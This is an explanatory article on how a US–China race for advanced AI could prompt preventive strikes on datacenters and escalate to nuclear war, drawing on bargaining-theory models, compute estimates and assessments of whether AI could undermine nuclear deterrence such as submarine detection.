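# Preventive strikes over AI dominance and the risk of nuclear war

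## How a race for AI could lead to an attack

A preventive strike over AI would be an attack by one state on another's AI programme, to stop it before it gives the other state an overwhelming advantage. If both states had nuclear weapons, the attack could escalate to nuclear use. Discussion of the danger has centred on the United States and China, which are the two countries furthest ahead in AI and both have nuclear weapons.

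Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a rival's newest AI systems now do most of the work of building the next ones. Within a year or two, the service thinks, the rival may have weapons, hacking tools and an economy that outclass everything the government has. The service could be wrong. The government can try to catch up, steal the technology, negotiate or wait, and it can also attack the rival's datacenters while that would still make a difference. For such an attack to end in nuclear war, five things have to happen in order:

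1. The rival's lead in AI looks decisive.
2. The government believes that it is.
3. The government attacks the rival's AI project.
4. The rival retaliates instead of backing down.
5. The fighting crosses the nuclear threshold, meaning that one side uses a nuclear weapon.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would occur about 3 percent of the time (one in 32). This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. A government that uses more force to be surer of crippling a rival's AI programme also makes retaliation more likely, because the rival would find a heavier attack harder to leave unanswered.

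The strategist Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect of AI matters more for stability than how fast it is really advancing. Heads of government may not believe in a lead that engineers consider decisive, or may believe in one that does not exist. Mueller's essay appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race, but he thinks fear would lead to an attack only if deterrence also failed. Deterrence has mostly held, with wars between states rare over the past 80 years.

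The first country to develop advanced AI might also attack, to remain the only one that has it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

### The basic terms

Strategists distinguish preventive from pre-emptive attacks by how close the danger is. A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack, for instance because it sees crews fuelling missiles, and preventively when no attack is near but it expects to be worse off if it has to fight later. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal and that merely preventive war usually is not. Bombing a datacenter because of what its AI might make possible in three years is plainly preventive. The distinction can be less clear in a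 crisis, because a state that expects an air raid on its datacenters next week has a pre-emptive reason to hit the bombers on the ground. Mueller uses "preventive attack" loosely to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as attacks with physical weapons.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses roughly this definition. Mueller's definition also requires that the AI can improve itself without human help, which is the main reason to expect a sudden jump in national power. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

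A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against any rival and keep doing so. How advanced a country's AI would have to be to provide that lead depends on nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy its attacker in response. This requires second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as submarines at sea or mobile launchers on roads.

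*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberweapons, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also find their submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down their missiles, leaving them unable to threaten nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, doubts that AGI could disable the deterrent of a state whose nuclear forces are well prepared. CNAS argues more broadly that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might sometimes fail. But a government that fears a rival's strategic monopoly fears for its survival, and it may act before experts agree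 on whether such a monopoly is possible.

Deterrence, or discouraging an attack, comes in two main kinds. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail. For an AI programme, that could mean air defences, hardened buildings, better computer security and spare capacity elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. Mueller finds a weakness in each. A state pays for most of its defences up front, and a rival can attack where they are weak. Threats of punishment are credible against a large bombardment but much less so against a small act of sabotage, especially when the victim cannot prove who did it. Mueller adds reassurance as another tool, since a rival that does not expect to suffer from losing the race has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors build on deterrence with a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage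 any bid for AI dominance.

### Why AI projects are exposed

Frontier AI, the most capable at any given time, runs on compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they supply. Training a leading model ties up a very large number of these chips on a single job. Because the chips exchange data constantly, developers pack them close together in clusters that fill a building or a campus and have the power supply and cooling of heavy industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US economic output. It also found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

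Nobody can hide construction on this scale for long. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, studied a Chinese campus using commercial satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated the power available to the computers. They then used chip sales figures to estimate the likely number of chips. They could tell that buildings were in use from water vapour over a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans.

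Their method's central estimate was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. A photograph of a roof also doesn't show what the machines inside are training or how well the training is going. A government might therefore know quite accurately where a rival's AI project is but have only a poor idea of whether it is close to anything dangerous.

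Chip production is even more concentrated. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe Taiwan as central to it, which ties the AI race to the most dangerous territorial dispute between Washington and Beijing. Destroying a chip factory would slow a rival's growth for years, but the rival could keep using the chips it already had. Mueller points out that a war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI facilities for reasons unrelated to fear of an AI lead. Those attacks would not be preventive strikes in the sense used here.

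There is a serious case that AI infrastructure is less exposed to attack than it looks. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 datacenter facilities in China alone for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). A RAND analyst argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. Most datacenters do ordinary work, so the SemiAnalysis total overstates how many matter for frontier training. The number an attacker would have to hit depends on its goal. Delaying one training project might take a strike on a single campus, while halting a whole country's AI would take far more. Even then, finished models could survive, because their owners can copy the files to other buildings.

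### What automated research could do to a lead

A lead of a few months in AI might frighten a rival into war, though the same lead in an ordinary technology would not, because AI systems can increasingly do AI research. Once they do much of it, a developer with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at the same time, and their discoveries make the next generation of artificial researchers better.

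In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought tries to estimate how much a lead in compute speeds up research. He assumes that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If both sides' AI is equally capable, he estimates that the American lab would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of the compute ratio. The speedup is smaller than the compute lead because some research steps have to wait for others, which limits how much adding workers helps.

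Suppose a leader starts six months ahead and works nearly twice as fast as the follower. After a year the follower has made twelve months of progress and the leader nearly twenty-three, so the gap has grown from six months to about seventeen, measured at the follower's pace. This calculation leaves out the way better AI speeds up research, which would widen the gap further. A government that is behind could conclude that its position will only get worse, and that an attack would help it more now than later.

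Parrack sees a second advantage in having more compute. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. An American lab could match that half-unit, which would leave the United States 8.5 units for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining 0.5.

A rival would have less reason to attack, however, if it could copy the leading models. Parrack himself warns that a rival could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, or by distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of someone else's. Mueller assumes that more than a few years would pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide adoption by major economies and militaries, which would also give a worried rival time to respond in other ways. If he is right, a research lead of seventeen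 months may never become a military one.

### The race in late 2026

American models are ahead, but estimates of their lead vary. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), published in November, the writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months, while Parrack puts it at a few months. Reports in the autumn disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese developers making up for scarce compute with efficiency. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this explained only part of the Chinese progress. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed,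 2026) was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

These figures can all be roughly right. A few percentage points of performance may take months to gain, and a test on which the best models from both countries do well will show little difference between them. The disagreement itself matters to the chain because a government inclined to alarm can find a respectable figure to support its fears.

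The gap in compute is much larger and less open to dispute. Dan Wang puts US capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times. Cottier and Bye found that Huawei's Horinger campus, probably one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX datacenter in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Growth at Horinger will not close that gap soon. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's datacenter directory, projects that the site will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips now to 141,000 by early 2028.

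Chips hold China back more than buildings or electricity. Counting datacenters of every kind, Everlyn and colleagues give the United States 56 gigawatts of capacity and China more than 24, so the American total is a little over twice as large. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

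China therefore has more reason than the United States to fear the next few years, at least if automated research makes compute decisive. But China's leaders may not see it that way. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Chinese policy but does not guide the country's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of the technology themselves, in which case they would have reason to spy but not to attack. American policymakers have worries too. CNAS recommends that they use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might act to keep China from reaching AGI.

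No state is publicly known to have attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead, and the 2026 strikes on datacenters in the Gulf do not fit that description. All the evidence about the risk is therefore indirect. It includes theoretical models of when a rival's rise gives a state reason to fight, technical studies of whether AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, strategists' arguments over threats of sabotage, and simulations of strikes on computing power. Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer a historical comparison, and recent incidents and official statements give some idea of how governments now regard datacenters as targets. The evidence on retaliation and nuclear use comes from military doctrine, earlier crises, exercises and forecasts.

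## Formal theory: when fear of a rival's rise leads to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of taking it by force, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 40 from fighting, which is half of 100 minus the 10 in damage. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 is therefore better for both. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range.

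In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states still fight when such deals exist, and gave two answers that do not depend on leaders being irrational. The first is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has reason to bluff about both, so the rival may dismiss a genuine warning and demand too much. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it.

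### Why a rising state's promises fail

A rising state usually wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise moderation. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. The declining state foresees this and compares a war today, which it might win, with the poor terms it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it attacks because it fears the peace a stronger rival could impose, and that it need not expect an invasion. On this reasoning, a government might bomb a rival's datacenters without believing that the rival wanted a war.

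Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise to hold back would have been pointless, because everyone knew Russia could break it once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped early in the crisis that Russia would give way. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. Fear of a rival's AI might similarly make a government less willing to back down in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

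In Fearon's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up from p1 now to p2 in the next period and stays there. The declining state's cost of war is c, on a scale where controlling everything in dispute for one period is worth 1. A discount factor, δ, measures patience: a benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today. The declining state attacks if

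δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the loss of power. The right side is small when states are patient, because the war harms the state once, while the loss of power harms it in every later period. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the right side is 0.01. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 30 to 40 percent, the left side is 0.06, which is enough for the state to attack.

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism can explain coups, civil wars and several kinds of war between states. In each, a temporarily weak party has to offer a temporarily strong one enough concessions to prevent a fight. It can hand over what it has today and promise a share of what comes later, but it cannot credibly promise so much that it would do better by fighting once it is strong. If power shifts slowly, these concessions are enough to keep the peace. They fall short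 if the shift within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. Speed therefore matters as well as size, because a rise that takes thirty years leaves time for many small adjustments, while a jump in AI capabilities over eighteen months might not.

For very patient states, Powell's condition for a preventive war becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth of the goods, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, the increase would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. No shift in power, however large, makes it rational in this model to start a war that would destroy half or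 more of what is at stake.

A full nuclear war would surely exceed that limit. But a government considering a strike on a few datacenters faces only a chance of nuclear war, so the expected destruction might be far below one-half.

Powell also warns that better information does not always make war less likely. British leaders became more willing to fight in 1939 as they grew surer of Hitler's aims, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. In an AI race, intelligence that confirmed a rival's breakthrough could be more dangerous than continued doubt.

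### A worked example

A simplified version of these models has only two periods, now and later. A government that expects to fall behind has a chance q1 of winning a war now and q2 of winning one later. (These are its own chances, whereas Fearon's p1 and p2 are the rival's.) A war costs it c. Controlling everything in dispute is worth 1 in the present period and W over the whole future, and whoever wins a war takes everything for good. By attacking now, the government can expect

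q1(1 + W) − c

If it waits, the most its rival can do for it now is to concede everything in the present period, worth 1. The rival cannot credibly promise to be as generous later. Once it is strong, it will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is what the government could then expect from a war: q2W − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. So the government attacks if

q1(1 + W) − c > 1 + max(0, q2W − c)

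where max(0, q2W − c) means whichever of the two values is larger. The table applies this condition to five sets of invented numbers.

| Situation | q1 | q2 | c | W | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Mild decline, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| Steep decline, costlier war | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
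| Steep decline, costlier war, more valuable future | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 7.2 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Steep decline, nuclear retaliation, more valuable future | 0.7 | 0.05 | 8 | 10 | −0.3 | 1.0 | Wait |

If the government faces a steep decline and war would do it little damage, attacking is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. Waiting is worth only 1, because the government would lose more from a later war than it could expect to gain. It therefore attacks, even though its rival has offered everything it can for the present. If the decline is mild, the government could still fight well later, so the rival has to keep offering it good terms, and waiting is better.

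Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.5 prevents the attack when the future is worth no more than the present, but makes little difference when the future is worth ten times as much. Some people expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently. A leader who agrees will put a very high value on W, and ordinary military costs will look small by comparison.

The expected cost of nuclear retaliation can still outweigh the gain. With W at 10 and a steep decline, attacking stops being worthwhile once c passes 6.7. The table's figure of 8 is above that limit, but real retaliation is uncertain. Suppose the attack itself costs 0.5 and a nuclear war would cost another 50, more than four times the value of everything in dispute. The expected cost reaches 6.7 when the chance of nuclear war is about 12 percent, so a government that believed these numbers would attack at a 10 percent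 risk of nuclear war.

### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is the possibility that a strike only delays the rival. It assumes that victory ends the contest for good. Bombing a datacenter destroys chips and buildings, but the rival keeps its engineers and perhaps copies of its models, and it can rebuild. If a successful strike secured only a tenth of the future before the rival recovered, then with W at 10 and c at 0.5, the value of attacking would fall from 7.2 to 0.7 × (1 + 1) − 0.5 = 0.9, and waiting would again be slightly better. The strike would have to secure a little more than 11 percent of the future to be better than waiting. An attacker could use the delay to catch up, which would make the strike worth more. It could also strike again, but each strike would incur c and risk retaliation.

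The example also treats a state that loses the AI race as nearly helpless. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, published thirty years after his article, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state would not be. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with that of the United States but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He writes that conflicts between major powers used to resemble wrestling matches, decided by size and strength, but that between nuclear powers they resemble auctions, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A state that had fallen behind in AI could therefore still prevail in a conflict over interests it considered vital.

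If Fearon is right, the government in the example would keep much of the future's value without fighting. Attacking is worth 7.2, and waiting becomes the better choice once the government's deterrent preserves more than 6.2 of the 10 at stake.

A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, a practice called compensation. Powell, drawing on Fearon's later work, adds that concessions that shift power gradually need not lead to war, but a single concession that shifts it abruptly can, as when a state cedes a strategic mountain pass. Chips are easy to share in small lots, but sharing a sudden AI breakthrough might shift power abruptly.

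The example leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. In a separate model, Powell considers a state that must keep buying weapons forever to deter an attack, and finds that it may prefer one war to that permanent expense. A government that could stay level in AI only by spending a large part of its national income every year might reason the same way.

### Attacks made on suspicion

In Fearon's model, both sides know how power will shift. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) changes this assumption. It points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival could see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from making it, and peace would hold. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to finish in secret and present the rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this,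 so it may strike without conclusive evidence, and may even attack a state that has made no such investment.

The worked example, again with W at 10 and c at 0.5, suggests how little evidence might be enough to justify an attack when a government is unsure whether its rival is close to decisive AI. If the rival is close, waiting is worth 1. If it isn't, the government's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and waiting is worth 7.5. Since attacking is worth 7.2, it is the better choice if the government sees more than about a 5 percent chance that the rival is close. If war costs 6 instead of 0.5, that threshold rises to 30 percent. A high cost of war therefore makes a government more reluctant to fight and also makes it demand better evidence.

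AI projects fit the dangerous case in Debs and Monteiro's theory fairly well, since satellite pictures don't reveal what a datacenter's chips are training. Greater openness might not bring the peace the theory predicts, either. In their model, openness prevents war because the investing state expects to be attacked if it goes ahead, but a state with nuclear weapons may doubt that anyone would dare to attack it.

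Uncertainty can also restrain governments. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict. A government that does not know whether it will decline has less reason to accept the certain losses of a war now.

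RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation and earlier shifts in power, finds that not knowing what AGI will be able to do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, because leaders can imagine the worst. The same uncertainty might also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date are unclear. The arithmetic above suggests that uncertainty encourages an attack if leaders think the worst case would be permanent and they would lose little by striking, but discourages one if they think a strike would bring heavy losses or only delay the rival.

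### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash made the most direct study of preventive war over AGI. They built a framework of the variables that shape pressure for preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They took rapid technical progress as given and asked what political effects it would have. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

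Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarized the RAND paper as finding that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter said this gives experts who advise governments an awkward choice, because leaders who know nothing about powerful AI cannot prepare for it, but leaders who understand how much it could change may feel more pressure to attack.

In the worked example, a strike is most tempting to leaders who think that the loser of the race would lose nearly everything permanently, and that a strike now could prevent this for good. With W at 10 and c at 0.5, a government holding all these beliefs would attack even if its chance of success were only 14 percent. Very few leaders may hold all of them, which would fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely. Leaders who expect AI to change the world gradually, or who trust their nuclear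 deterrent, have much less reason to attack.

The finding about monopolies reflects the fact that a state that alone has AGI, though already ahead, has the most to lose when a rival catches up. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.95 while it alone has AGI and will fall to 0.5 once its rival has AGI too. With W at 10, attacking is worthwhile for any cost up to 9.45, compared with 6.7 for the state in the table that fears a steep decline. The monopolist will accept a higher cost because it is more likely to win. It may also expect a lower cost if it thinks its AI can protect it from retaliation, and it no longer has to guess what AGI can do. But it might also be able to slow its rival without open war.

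In Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states should be peaceful because they grow stronger by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. A country that is catching up in AI may therefore not stay peaceful.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, though most of its reasoning concerns what strategists call preventive war. Its conclusion may be closer than it looks to the view that the danger is low, because a 5 percent chance of war would be low in absolute terms but significant given the stakes.

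### The "suicide region" and the nuclear comparison

Another group of models treats the AI race as a choice of how fast to move. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. The players in Tan's model cannot bomb or sabotage each other. Its main result is about reckless deployment, and it bears on military strikes only through a comparison with nuclear war.

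Two players race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy pays a cost of I. With probability p, its AGI works as intended and brings it a prize worth V. Otherwise the AGI causes a disaster in which each player loses D. In a winner-take-all race, a player gains by deploying first if V is greater than I/p. The size of D does not affect this threshold, because the player would face the same risk of disaster if its rival deployed. Without a rival, a player would deploy only if the prize also covered the expected loss from disaster, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

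With I = 10, D = 100 and p = 0.5, competition leads players to deploy at a value of 20, though deployment is worth its risks only above 120. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. Doubling D, the harm from the disaster, to 200 raises the upper limit to 220 but leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse disaster widens the region without slowing the race.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here p is the chance of disarming the other side, V is what the attacker would gain, I is the cost of the attack and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. A state that holds back avoids the damage, so the fear of it still counts. The attacker strikes only if V exceeds

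V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

With I = 10 and D = 100, the threshold for the gain is 120 if the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy. If the chance is 5 percent, the threshold rises to 2,100, which is 21 times the damage from retaliation. Survivable nuclear forces deter a first strike by making p, the chance of disarming the enemy, very small.

The formula does not fit an attack on datacenters very well, because it assumes that a failure to disarm the enemy always brings full retaliation. Such an attack would leave the victim's nuclear forces intact, so the chance of disarming it would be close to zero and V* would be enormous. But a state that had lost a datacenter might respond with conventional weapons, or not at all, so the threshold for attacking a datacenter could be far lower than the threshold for attacking an arsenal.

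Tan also claims that AI races have no equivalent of a second strike, because a state with a working AGI would dominate its rival in every domain. This claim depends on the winner taking everything. A loser with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could still destroy the winner's cities. The loser probably could not stop the winner from switching on an AGI, since few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that alone. But it could resist invasion and blackmail, and so keep part of what the winner would otherwise take.

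In Tan's equations, letting the loser keep a share S of the prize raises the threshold for deploying first to I/((1 − 2S)p). With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 20 to 100 if the loser keeps 40 percent, and if the loser keeps half, no prize is large enough to make deploying first worthwhile. Second-strike forces could therefore slow an AI race, though less directly than they deter a nuclear attack. Tan's claim holds only if AI can overcome those forces.

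Two of Tan's other results could bear on preventive strikes if the players had the option to attack. First, some players may believe that their own AGI would be safer than their rival's. Suppose a player puts its own chance of avoiding disaster at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.3. If a disaster means a loss of 100, deploying first is worth an extra 20 to that player, which is enough to make it deploy even if the AGI has no other value. The same belief would give a government that could not win the race a reason to sabotage its rival. Second, reliable monitoring reduces racing while both sides are far from AGI but can set off a sprint near the end. A government that learned it was about to lose might attack instead of sprinting.

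### Restraint and sabotage in RAND's models

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by putting less effort into reducing risk. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of acceleration, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

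This result differs from Tan's finding that a worse disaster does nothing to slow the race, because Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose a safer path that makes the resulting AGI less risky. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and a player that holds back only lets its rival run the same risk. Fear of a shared disaster can restrain governments if they can still influence each other's choices. However, neither country in the RAND model can attack the other, so the model cannot show whether a losing country would accept defeat.

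*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth but both choose sabotage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Each country then gains more from sabotage whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The result depends on sabotage taking few resources and bringing little punishment. If the victim's response always reduced the saboteur's gain by more than 1, holding back would be the better choice.

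Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Fearon described how this can fail with the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing betrayal later, because the betrayal may kill him. A country would have the same problem if it expected one successful act of sabotage, or one wonder weapon, to put it permanently at its rival's mercy.

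Fearon's article also explains why the option to strike first can be dangerous in itself. Suppose a state would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked first and 30 percent of the time if its enemy did. If each side's cost of war is a tenth of what is at stake, the 40-point advantage of striking first exceeds their combined costs of 20 points. Any division of the stakes then leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars, and notes that Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer peaceful deals that neither side would be tempted to break.

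In the last version of his model, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse of AI and its spread to others. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Governments facing a shared danger might therefore hold back from sabotage as well as reckless development, provided each believes its own restraint would reduce it.

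## Technical assessments: could an AI lead defeat a nuclear arsenal?

A country that falls behind in AI has little reason to risk war over a rival's datacenters unless it thinks AI could take away its nuclear deterrent, or could ruin the country in some way that nuclear weapons would not prevent. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than which country develops AGI first. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but they expect countries to take dangerous measures to preserve it if it comes under threat, whoever wins.

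An attacker could defeat a nuclear deterrent by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting leaders off from their forces, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could help with each method but that deterrence will probably survive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that deterrence might not survive. It says that the obstacle has always been cost, and that a country with a large AI lead could build the necessary systems cheaply by the mid-2030s.

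### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, three warheads survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of survival to about 1 in 5,800.

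Real failures would be correlated, because warheads share submarines, bases and commanders. If the 300 warheads sit on three submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each one, the average number of surviving warheads is still three. The chance that none survives rises to 97 percent, but in the other 3 percent of cases at least 100 survive. A single failure could also ruin the whole attack. If there is a 10 percent chance that a spy reveals the plan or that the targeting software misidentifies decoys as launchers, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however good its weapons are.

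No attacker could measure these probabilities in advance. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together and that nobody can test the whole operation. AI might produce better simulations of it, but leaders would find it very hard to tell whether the simulations were better or badly misleading.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a strike would have to be. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might gamble on a strike that would probably leave a few warheads intact, or at least make bolder threats.

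### Finding submarines

Submarines on patrol are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An attacker would need to search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, find every submarine at the same time and track them all until it could destroy them.

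Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could create a "transparent ocean". It might do so by combining signals too faint to be useful separately, such as a submerged submarine's sounds, the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull and the slight wake it leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, which suggests that a network able to watch every ocean is many years away.

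Recent research on detection gives more support to the defenders. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but incremental improvement. He concluded that none of the technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today. This weakens the case for a plan that relies on satellites, though it does not rule out a breakthrough in the 2030s. Quadir, of City St George's in London, is more pessimistic, arguing that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding the submarine's stealth. Both could be right, since individual submarines may become easier to find while a whole fleet remains hard to locate at once.

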